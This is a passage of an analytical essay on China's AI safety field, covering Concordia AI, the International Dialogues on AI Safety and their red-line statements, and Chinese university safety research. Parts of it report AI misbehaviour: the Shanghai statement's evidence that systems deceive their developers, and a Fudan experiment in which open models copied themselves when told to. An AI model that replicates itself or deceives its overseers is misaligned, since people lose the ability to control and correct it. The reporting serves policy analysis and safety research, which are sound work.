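- prepare responses in advance, which might include compulsory safety research and human oversight until a developer had shown its system to be safe

Tse told the ministers that China was already doing some of the testing. He said a government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded laboratories were checking models for cybersecurity risks and jailbreaks, and several academic labs were studying autonomy and the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology. Concordia's published version gives two examples of the academic work. One came from Microsoft Research Asia, a Chinese university and a Singaporean one. The other came from Yale, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the US National Institutes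 of Health and institutes in Montreal and Zurich. Chinese researchers took part in both, but four of the five institutions behind the second paper were in North America or Europe, which a minister who heard about work "in China" would probably not have expected.

Labenz's experience suggests that a good briefing can still leave a rosy impression. Introducing his 2025 interview with Tse, he told listeners that Chinese rules on testing consumer AI products before release were stronger than any American requirement, and that China did not sound like a country racing recklessly to superintelligence. He said he had never been there and was relying on Tse's account. After his own trip the following summer, he conceded that Chinese models had weaker safeguards than American ones. Both statements can be true, since a country can have stricter rules and weaker safeguards. But a governance specialist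 knows the rules best, while the safeguards matter more to anyone worried about what the models can do.

In October 2026, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed by Maxwell (2026) in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington that autumn, and its representatives appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and at events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. Anthropic did not answer Politico's request for comment.

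According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia is well placed to answer the second question but can only make an informed guess about the first, because Tse and Ng don't speak for the Chinese government. They can still correct an assumption Labenz kept hearing from Americans at a conference in 2025, that China will never slow down and so there is no point in asking.

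### Forums in Beijing and Shanghai

Concordia's forums bring together Chinese and foreign experts, usually at large conferences run by other organizations. In June 2023 Concordia co-hosted a full day on AI safety and alignment at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. Later that year, at a forum on international cooperation and governance, Tse moderated a discussion among speakers including Xie Xing of Microsoft Research Asia, Fu Jie of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. According to Concordia AI, they discussed how to test frontier models, how much research money should go to safety, and whether advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the most capable models might not be suitable for open release, though he added that keeping a model closed doesn't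 guarantee safety either.

The biggest venue is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened in July 2025 and where Concordia held its own safety and governance forum. Concordia was far from the only group raising the subject. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association held the first plenary session there to focus on AI safety, and that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the session about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. By then, officials with far more authority than Tse were giving much the same warnings.

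Concordia returned to the conference in July 2026, when President Xi Jinping attended for the first time, and held a Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The newsletter later summarized participants' views, including those of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the American sociologist Alondra Nelson; the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill; Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who has advised the Chinese government on AI. They discussed global governance, open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and recursive self-improvement (the prospect of AI systems building better AI systems). At the conference, Concordia also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models.

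Such forums at least give senior Chinese figures a respectable occasion to talk about severe risks in public, and let foreign scientists meet them. They are poor evidence that Concordia has persuaded anyone. Zhou's laboratory had written a risk management framework with Concordia the year before, so his presence in 2026 reflected an existing relationship. The people Concordia would most need to convince may never come, since someone who thinks AI safety is a Western plot is unlikely to spend an afternoon at a forum on it.

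### Advice, standards and a fellowship

Advising companies could do more than any forum, because it can change how developers test their models. Tse told Labenz that Concordia works directly with leading AI laboratories and companies, helping them write safety frameworks and adopt good practices. *AI Governance Talk*, the announcement of an event with one of Concordia's project managers, also mentions advice to leading AI companies and to policymakers. Before its framework with the Shanghai laboratory, Concordia co-wrote a report on releasing foundation models responsibly, a more pressing matter for Chinese developers than for most American ones.

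Few outsiders can check the results of Concordia's advice. The one partner Tse named as an example was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, not a company. If a Chinese developer starts testing whether its models could help with biological weapons, it may have done so on Concordia's advice, because a regulator asked, or because its own engineers were worried. Outsiders can't compare developers that took advice with those that didn't unless they know who the clients are.

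The fees create a second problem because Concordia publishes risk scores for frontier models through its monitoring platform, and it may be scoring models made by companies that pay it. The known results at least don't look lenient. According to the newsletter's August 2026 headline, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Through its work on standards, Concordia can influence companies that would never hire it. Tse said Concordia's staff take part in national standard-setting committees and advise government bodies. Its best-documented position is at the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. By 2024 the alliance had chosen Concordia as a deputy chief expert of its committee on AI safety governance, and GovAI's profile of Tse now describes him as an expert member of the safety committee. GovAI also lists him as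 an adviser on AI governance to the World AI Conference and an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella organization for the country's scientific societies.

These posts show that Chinese institutions consider Tse acceptable and probably useful, which is significant for an organization with foreign connections working on a subject some people in China distrust. They don't show what he changed. Many companies, researchers and officials contribute to a standard, and a sentence on loss of control might have gone into the final text without him. When Labenz suggested that Concordia and the EA-funded FAR.AI were close counterparts, Tse agreed that their missions had a lot in common but said that Concordia was also heavily involved in national policy and standards.

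Of Concordia's methods, training looks most like EA field-building in the West. After its lectures on alignment, Concordia organized what it calls the first AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship in China. The 2024 report gives the fellowship a single line. It would be most useful to know how many fellows there were and how many now work on frontier safety, since the EA explanation depends on companies hiring people the movement trained. A handful of graduates in relevant jobs at Alibaba or DeepSeek would be better evidence of Concordia's influence than any number of panels. Training bears more on the EA explanation than the rest of Concordia's work does, but its results are the hardest to see.

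### Research priorities in Singapore

Singapore gives Concordia a place to work with both Chinese and American institutions when they find it awkward to deal with each other directly. On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety, whose participants drew up the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. The document divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. Tse contributed to it, as did Ng (Singapore Conference on AI, *Kwan Yee NG*, 2025). Tse now sits on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety.

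Agreeing on research topics is much easier than agreeing on limits on AI. Laboratories in Beijing and California can both work on measuring dangerous abilities without giving up an advantage, and neither needs its government's approval to agree that the question is important. For the same reason, the consensus commits nobody to anything. Concordia's role is hard to separate from everyone else's because it had two contributors among many and the priorities were already familiar to researchers in the field.

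In July 2025, three months after the meeting, Concordia published a report on AI safety in Singapore, arguing that a small country without its own frontier developers could still help shape international norms. Concordia had been doing similar surveys in China, and the report gave its Singapore office a local subject.

### Does anyone in China listen?

One could object that Concordia mainly influences Westerners. Its newsletter and annual reports are in English, and it has spent much of its effort on summits, foreign podcasts and visits to American companies, where listeners are eager to hear from someone in Beijing who shares their worries. A cynic might say that it mainly reassures foreigners, and that Chinese developers would behave no differently if it closed.

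The first half of the objection is partly right, and it also describes what Tse set out to do in 2018. But English publications are a poor guide to an organization's Chinese work, because they are the part that foreigners see. Concordia also has a WeChat account, and it ran its lectures and fellowship for people in China. The industry alliance and the World AI Conference are Chinese bodies with no need for a guide to their own country. Consulting fees from mainland companies are in some ways better evidence than either, since companies don't usually pay for advice they have no use for. (They may, of course, have wanted help with foreign regulators and customers more than with dangerous models.)

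Concordia's foreign audience probably also helps it in China. Organizers who want a Shanghai conference to look international benefit from someone who can bring Bengio, and American researchers give Tse more attention because he has posts at Chinese institutions. His influence in China is therefore hard to separate from his influence in the West. Chinese institutions may also have given him some of those posts mostly for his contacts abroad, rather than out of interest in frontier safety.

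The second half of the objection, that Chinese developers would behave the same without Concordia, is harder to answer. Concordia's seats, invitations and fees show that it has access to Chinese institutions, but not that it changes what they do. The strongest evidence of an effect is the framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because a state-backed laboratory put its name to a document about severe risks. But Zhou and his colleagues may have wanted such a framework anyway and chosen Concordia to help write it.

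## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did a few people in China. Anyone who wanted to arrange talks between Chinese and Western scientists could now start by contacting the signatories.

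TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI principles four years earlier. The statement's own, longer list also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, a research scientist at ByteDance, and Brian Tse of Concordia. The company researchers signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies.

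The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. A single sentence suits that aim because people can sign it without agreeing on what to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began five months later. Each meeting produces a statement with policy recommendations, some of them expensive, so signatories have to agree to more.

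### The conveners and the organizers

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Yao is China's only winner. Russell wrote *Human Compatible*. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, had founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Because Yao and Zhang were among the conveners, the dialogues seem better described as a joint project than as a Western one that Chinese scientists agreed to attend.

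The staff behind the meetings were Western and had ties to effective altruism. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue and then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page on FAR.AI's website. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at GovAI, where Tse is a policy affiliate. FAR.AI gave the forum a legal and financial home from 2023. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May that the forum had become an independent nonprofit and that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined its board in a personal capacity.

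The forum also overlaps with Concordia. The *Safe AI Forum* page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists Yawen Duan under Concordia's name and describes him as a senior researcher at the forum. Tse signed the statement from the 2025 dialogue. A Chinese laboratory that knows both organizations may therefore not have heard from two independent groups.

Contact continues between one dialogue and the next. In March 2026, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence, where they held a seminar on AI safety with experts including Yao, the college's dean. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes both the visit and the London dialogue, which took place a month later.

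### How a meeting produces a statement

A dialogue lasts two to four days. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day presenting their research and comparing ideas about regulation, then agreed on a statement. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but doesn't name them. FAR.AI hosted the organizer at the time.

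One day is little time to negotiate several paragraphs of policy, so the organizers probably bring a draft. The wording can still change late. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels printed what he presented as the full recommendations of the Venice dialogue of September 2024. In his version, new funds for independent safety research should eventually reach a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) ("AI safety is a 'global public good'") gives the target only as "a significant fraction". Gardels may well have had an earlier draft, which was changed because someone thought a third was too much.

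The organizers call the results consensus statements, but they represent agreement only among the people who sign. Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of the more than 20 experts at the first dialogue signed. Some signatories took part remotely, including Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi in the Venice discussions and Bengio in the 2025 Shanghai dialogue.

### Five meetings, from red lines to cyberattacks

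The first dialogue took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The scientists released their statement on 31 October, just before the summit at Bletchley Park. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research center at Berkeley, reproduces it. The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the most advanced ones. They asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted "clear red lines" that would trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, but they did not say where the lines should be.

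The Beijing dialogue, on 10–11 March 2024, filled that gap. The Safe AI Forum held it with BAAI. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- seek undue power or influence
- give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
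- carry out cyberattacks on its own that do serious financial or similar damage
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of doing any of these things

The signatories would require developers to show, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules fell short of a global standard would lose access to global markets. The lines are vaguer than they look because they rely heavily on the words "undue" and "substantial". A good chemistry model gives a little help to almost anyone who works with chemicals, and the statement doesn't specify how much help would be too much.

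Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, attended and signed. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) reported that he found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

The Safe AI Forum partnered with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, for the Venice dialogue on 5–8 September 2024. The main demand, that countries treat AI safety as a global public good, was already in the Oxford statement. The scientists added a way to enforce the red lines. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, which they defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design was safe. National safety authorities would meet through an international body and prepare joint plans for emergencies. Researchers would develop ways to check whether developers, and eventually other countries, were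 telling the truth about their models.

The last item matters most for China and the United States, since neither is likely to accept limits on AI if it can't tell whether the other is cheating. Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

The Shanghai dialogue, on 22–25 July 2025, focused on misalignment and loss of control. Its hosts were the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The signatories cited growing evidence that some existing systems could deceive their developers and tended to do so. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

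In *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* ("Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems"), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025) contrasted this focus on alignment and control with the Beijing statement's concern about misuse. This slightly overstates the difference, since self-replication, power-seeking and deception were already three of the five Beijing red lines. The bigger change was in the evidence. The Beijing statement listed things AI should never do, and sixteen months later the scientists cited cases in which AI had started to do one of them.

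The London dialogue took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The scientists' main worry was people using AI to attack other people. They warned that within a year, terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") contains the full statement in Chinese and English. The statement treats loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, mostly as a possible later risk.

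The abilities of the newest models explain much of this change. The statement notes that these models could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The new subject may also be easier for diplomats, because officials in Beijing and Washington can disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control and still agree on the need to stop criminals from shutting down hospitals. The signatories said the two countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

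The demands made in London would burden Chinese developers more than most, because so many of them release open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The signatories, who included Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, therefore wanted developers to test models with dangerous cyber abilities before release and to delay the release where necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked developers of open models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

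### Who pays for the dialogues

The Safe AI Forum does not take money from AI companies. Its largest known donor is Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists two grants to the forum on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, totaling $1,167,513. Both were made between 2023, when the forum began, and late 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps distribute Jaan Tallinn's money, reportedly gave $500,000 in 2024.

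The Packard Foundation made one-year grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Packard was set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife. It is not an EA funder, and it classes the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance. Open Philanthropy's grants total about two and a half times Packard's, not counting Tallinn's money.

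The dialogues might have happened without EA money, since meetings this small are cheap compared with building a research field, and four scientists of this standing could probably have found another sponsor. But Packard's first grant came only in 2025, after the scientists had met at least three times and the forum had started out inside FAR.AI, a large Open Philanthropy grantee. Packard's interest may also be partly connected to the movement's, as its board chair and a trustee signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, along with Moskovitz and Tallinn.

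These sums exclude anything spent by the hosts, which in Beijing and Shanghai included Chinese institutes. The law on overseas nonprofits is less of an obstacle to short meetings than to grants, which may be one reason EA donors could fund the dialogues but funded little technical research in China.

### Had the Chinese signatories already made up their minds?

Twenty-five people from institutions in mainland China signed at least one of the first four statements. Most of the names and affiliations below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The letters stand for Oxford (O), Beijing (B), Venice (V) and Shanghai (S), and the last column lists any public sign that the person was concerned about severe AI risks before first signing.

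| Institution | Signatories | Earlier concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao (O, B, V, S); Zhang Ya-Qin (O, B, V, S); Fu Ying (B, V, S); Xue Lan (B, V, S); He Tianxing (V, S); Xu Wei (S) | Yao: convened the dialogues. Zhang: extinction statement, 2023. Fu: in part, 2019 remarks. Xue: paper on extreme risks, 2023. He and Xu: none known |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Zhang Hongjiang (O, B, V); Huang Tiejun (B); Wang Zhongyuan (B, V) | Zhang: endorsed Russell's book, 2021. Huang: articles, 2015 and 2021. Wang: none known |
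| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi (O, B, V) | Beijing principles, 2019; extinction statement, 2023 |
| Peking University | Yang Yaodong (B, V) | Already led an alignment research group |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao (V, S); Yang Chao (V); Fu Jie (S) | Fu: spoke at a Concordia forum, 2023. Lu and Yang: none known |
| Fudan University | Gao Qiqi (S); Pan Xudong (S) | Gao: paper on extreme risks, 2023. Pan: research on self-replicating AI |
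| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Wei Kai (S); Hu Naying (S) | None known |
| Zhipu AI | Zhang Peng (B); Tang Jie (V) | None known |
| ByteDance | Li Hang (B) | None known |
| StepFun | Zhu Yibo (S) | None known |
| RealAI | Tian Tian (B, S) | None known |
| AsiaInfo and China Broadband Capital | Tian Suning (B) | None known |
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse (S) | Since about 2018 |

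The Oxford dialogue gathered people who were already persuaded. Three of its four Chinese signatories had a record of concern, and the fourth, Yao, had helped convene the meeting. Of the 21 people who first signed at later dialogues, eight had some such record and 13 had no known record. The later dialogues therefore added new names to a statement about catastrophic risk.

Those 13 shouldn't be counted as converts, because most people never publish their worries about AI, and some of the 13 had professional reasons for an interest in safety. RealAI, for instance, sells AI security products. The records of the other eight aren't all independent of the dialogues. Xue and Gao's 2023 paper appeared days after the Oxford meeting, and their co-authors included Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin.

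Who signs also depends on who hosts. BAAI co-hosted in Beijing, and three of its leaders signed there. None of them signed in Shanghai, where the new Chinese signatories included staff of both local host institutes and two academics from Fudan, a Shanghai university. Only five of the 13 Chinese signatories in Beijing signed again in Shanghai. This looks more like organizers inviting people nearby than concern spreading from one institution to the next. Hosts don't always sign, though. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but isn't listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

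Better evidence of persuasion would be a Chinese scientist or executive who had publicly dismissed these risks, attended a dialogue and then signed a statement. The table contains no clear case, though Fu Ying comes closest. In 2019 she said superintelligence was still a long way off, and in 2024 she signed a statement that AI could pose existential risks "within our lifetimes". But those two views are compatible, and the release of ChatGPT in between changed many people's expectations, including those of people who had not attended a dialogue.

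### Which companies signed

The signatories from Chinese developers of large AI models include Zhipu's chief executive (Beijing) and chief scientist (Venice), ByteDance's head of research (Beijing) and a co-founder of StepFun (Shanghai). No employee of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements. Some people at these companies may still have heard the arguments, because the scientists met unnamed Chinese technology executives after the Shanghai discussions. Kai-Fu Lee met the scientists in Beijing but didn't sign.

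Western companies were barely better represented. Anthropic was the only leading Western developer with an employee listed as such among the signatories of those four statements; OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who signed in Shanghai, was an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, though. The dialogues are mostly for academics, so a Chinese company's absence is weak evidence that it doesn't care about safety.

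Zhipu offers the best evidence that attendance matters, though the evidence is weak. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the only Chinese frontier company to sign the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, but the company did not join the Seoul commitments. With only two companies to compare, their managers or their plans for selling abroad could easily explain the difference.

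In September 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's center at Tsinghua, wrote that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had recently spoken in public about AGI and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Tang had signed the Venice statement, while Liang, who had signed none of the first four statements, had apparently begun to talk about the same subjects.

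### Statements that bind nobody

One objection to the dialogues is that their statements don't bind governments or companies, and their history gives this objection some force. The scientists called for compulsory registration of advanced models at the Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings, and the repetition suggests that governments were not acting on it. The target for safety spending became weaker. In Oxford and Beijing the signatories asked for a third of AI research budgets, but the Venice statement asked for "a significant fraction" and the London statement gives no figure. Neither Zhipu nor ByteDance is known to have come close to a third, though a senior person from each company had endorsed the target in Beijing.

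The usual reply is that the statements made it easier for Chinese scientists to warn that AI may escape human control, because Yao, Fu and Xue had already signed the same warning. Without such support, a researcher who says this can seem eccentric or, worse, seem to be repeating a foreign argument for slowing China down.

Singer and colleagues make a version of this argument, based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Communist Party documents. They argue that when senior Chinese figures took part in international forums and publications, AI safety gained legitimacy at home as a possible policy priority, though one that ranked below economic growth. Their main examples are the Bletchley summit and the 2023 extinction statement, but their reasoning applies equally well to the dialogues. Zhang Ya-Qin goes further in *Scientists Call for Global AI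 Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, which quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies. However, he helped found the dialogues and gave no example of a policy.

The dialogues give Chinese researchers some visible cover for working on AI safety. Tsinghua published the Oxford, Venice and London statements in full in Chinese, and Huanqiu, a state-run news site, reported the Shanghai scientists' warning about loss of control without disapproval. A doctoral student who wants to study deceptive AI can show those pages to a supervisor to justify the topic. Fu, Yao and Xue also went on to prominent roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association, so signing the statements evidently did not harm them.

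Yet the first signatories seem to have needed cover least. Huang and Zeng had both spoken out before the dialogues began, without apparent damage to their careers. If the statements made it safer to speak, the main beneficiaries were probably younger researchers and company employees, and hardly any of them have said publicly whether the statements helped. The claim that the statements provided cover is therefore plausible but rests mostly on the testimony of senior people. It also concerns what Chinese scientists can say rather than policy. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that China's growing role in international discussions had not yet led to substantial domestic policy on frontier safety, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese models.

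## Safety research at Chinese universities and public laboratories

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly since 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to May 2024. The July 2026 edition reported around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

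Universities and state-backed laboratories produce most Chinese AI safety research. Several were publishing on safety before their first known contact with an EA-linked organization, so the dates of their papers matter as much as the number of papers in assessing EA influence.

### What the count includes

Concordia includes a paper or preprint in its dataset if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it studies a frontier model, meaning a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. The 2024 dataset starts in April 2023 and averaged six papers a month over its first seven months. The whole dataset must therefore have held about 130 papers, few enough for a handful of people to read.

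The rise from 15 papers a month to 57 is 3.8-fold, but it compares a six-month average with a single month, April. If Chinese researchers were publishing at a steady underlying rate of 57 papers a month, chance alone would often move one month's count up or down by seven or eight (roughly the square root of 57), and conference deadlines would move it further. Even if April was unusually high and the usual rate was only 45, output would have tripled in about two years.

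It is harder to choose a baseline for the rise. Stanford University's AI Index put the increase in AI publications worldwide at about 20% between 2022 and 2023, and two years at that pace would turn 15 papers a month into about 22, far short of 57. But that baseline is too low, because research on large language models, which is nearly all Concordia counts, grew much faster than AI research as a whole after ChatGPT came out. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2022 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the count without doing any more safety research than before. Such switching probably explains a good part of the early growth. It should explain less of the rise since mid-2025, because most people who were going to switch had done so by then.

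Since Concordia has a stake in the field's growth, an outside count is a useful check. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, has made a separate count, though for an earlier period and with a much broader definition. It found about 30,000 papers on AI safety worldwide between 2017 and 2022, about 12% of them with Chinese authors. That works out at roughly 50 Chinese papers a month, while Concordia found six a month in mid-2023. Nobody could join these two counts into one series. Together they suggest that China already had plenty of researchers working on safety in some sense, and that the growth since 2023 has been in work on the newest models. (Even this count is not entirely independent of effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy paid to set up the Georgetown center that runs the observatory.)

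Concordia sorts the papers in its dataset into categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Its idea of safety is therefore close to the one EA donors have funded, which makes the dataset mostly suitable for testing the EA explanation. But Concordia's staff may overlook Chinese research that addresses the same dangers in different terms, which would make institutions outside the movement's reach look less productive than they are. Concordia has published the dataset, so readers can check it for such omissions.

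The comparison between Chinese and Western output is much less certain. Nathan Labenz said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that two chatbots had estimated American or English-speaking output at between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. On those estimates, China could be level with the West or several times behind.

The number of research groups has risen too. In May 2024 Concordia listed 11 key groups, two fewer than in October 2023, because it had tightened its criteria. Each group now needed at least one senior researcher who was among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers. By July 2026 the list had 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. A fixed threshold of three papers gets easier to meet as researchers publish more, so the longer list adds little evidence of growth. It does suggest that the work has spread beyond a handful of prolific professors.

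In 2024 Concordia also tried to judge the quality of the research. In eight of the 11 groups, a senior safety author had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or ranked in the top 2% of scientists in the field by citations. These honors show that established researchers had taken up the subject, but they were mostly for other work, so they are weak evidence of the safety papers' quality.

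### Which came first, the research or the contact

The table lists, for each of eight institutions, an early example of its safety work and its first known contact with an EA-linked person or organization. "Safety" is meant broadly here because most of these groups worked on other topics before frontier safety.

| Institution | Early safety work | First known EA-linked contact |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Attacks on image classifiers, 2017 | Two professors signed the extinction statement, May 2023 |
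| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing principles, 2019 | Brian Tse's work with the academy, around 2019 |
| Zeng Yi's groups | Beijing principles, 2019 | Paper with Cambridge researchers, 2020 |
| Fudan University | Privacy attacks on language models, 2020 | Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 |
| Peking University (Yang Yaodong's group) | BeaverTails dataset, July 2023 | Survey with Concordia staff, October 2023 |
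| Shanghai AI Laboratory | FLAMES benchmark, November 2023 | Venice dialogue, September 2024 |
| Tianjin University | Survey of alignment, September 2023 | None known |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | R-Judge benchmark for AI agents, January 2024 | None known |

Some of the contact dates are probably too late, because conversations at conferences usually leave no record, unlike signatures or joint papers. Yang's survey, for example, must have taken months to write, so his group and Concordia presumably knew each other by the summer of 2023.

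*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* is the clearest case of an EA-linked organization taking part in Chinese research. About two dozen people wrote it, including Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and Yawen Duan of Concordia. It introduced Chinese students to most of the topics that Western alignment researchers debate, including deceptive models and how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

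Yang's group already had a technical program of its own. The usual way to make a chatbot behave is to have people compare its answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and then train the chatbot to score well with that second model. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In a method called Safe RLHF, the group asked people to judge the two separately, and trained one model to predict a reward R for helpfulness and another to predict a cost C for harm. The chatbot then learns to

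maximize the average of R, while keeping the average of C below a fixed limit.

During training, the algorithm puts more weight on avoiding harm when the answers exceed the limit and less when they are well under it. The method works with any definition of harm, so it works equally well for content safety. This is one reason Chinese companies might want it, whatever they think about catastrophic risk.

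The group's later papers are closer to frontier safety. One describes training a small model to correct a larger one's answers, which the group calls weak-to-strong correction and which could help people keep control of systems they can't fully check. Another, which won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2025, found that language models tend to slide back toward the behavior they learned in their original training when they are trained further, so safety training may be shallower than it looks. That is a concern for China, whose companies release many models that anyone can retrain.

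At Tsinghua, research on the robustness of neural networks goes back to about 2017, and a group under Huang Minlie was studying offensive and dangerous chatbot replies by 2021. Contact with the effective altruism movement can't have started either line of work. It may have had more influence on the AI safety hub that Tsinghua's College of AI opened in July 2026. A delegation from the Safe AI Forum had visited Tsinghua four months earlier, according to Tsinghua IIIS, but the college's dean, Andrew Yao, had been convening dialogues with Western scientists since 2023 and probably didn't get the idea from the visit.

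Labenz attended the opening. According to Cognitive Revolution, one of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. Speakers repeatedly said they wanted to emulate Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two shared workplaces for safety researchers that Open Philanthropy has funded. The hub plans to host visitors from abroad and to pay for its own students to spend time at similar places. Presenters also credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and Redwood Research. These Western nonprofits test AI systems or study how to control them, and most have received EA money. The EA movement had therefore supplied at least a model for the new institute.

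Fudan's best-known safety paper came out in December 2024, seven months before anyone from the university signed a statement at the dialogues. Pan Xudong and his colleagues gave two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software for running commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. OpenAI and Google had recently rated the risk of self-copying as low for their own, stronger models.

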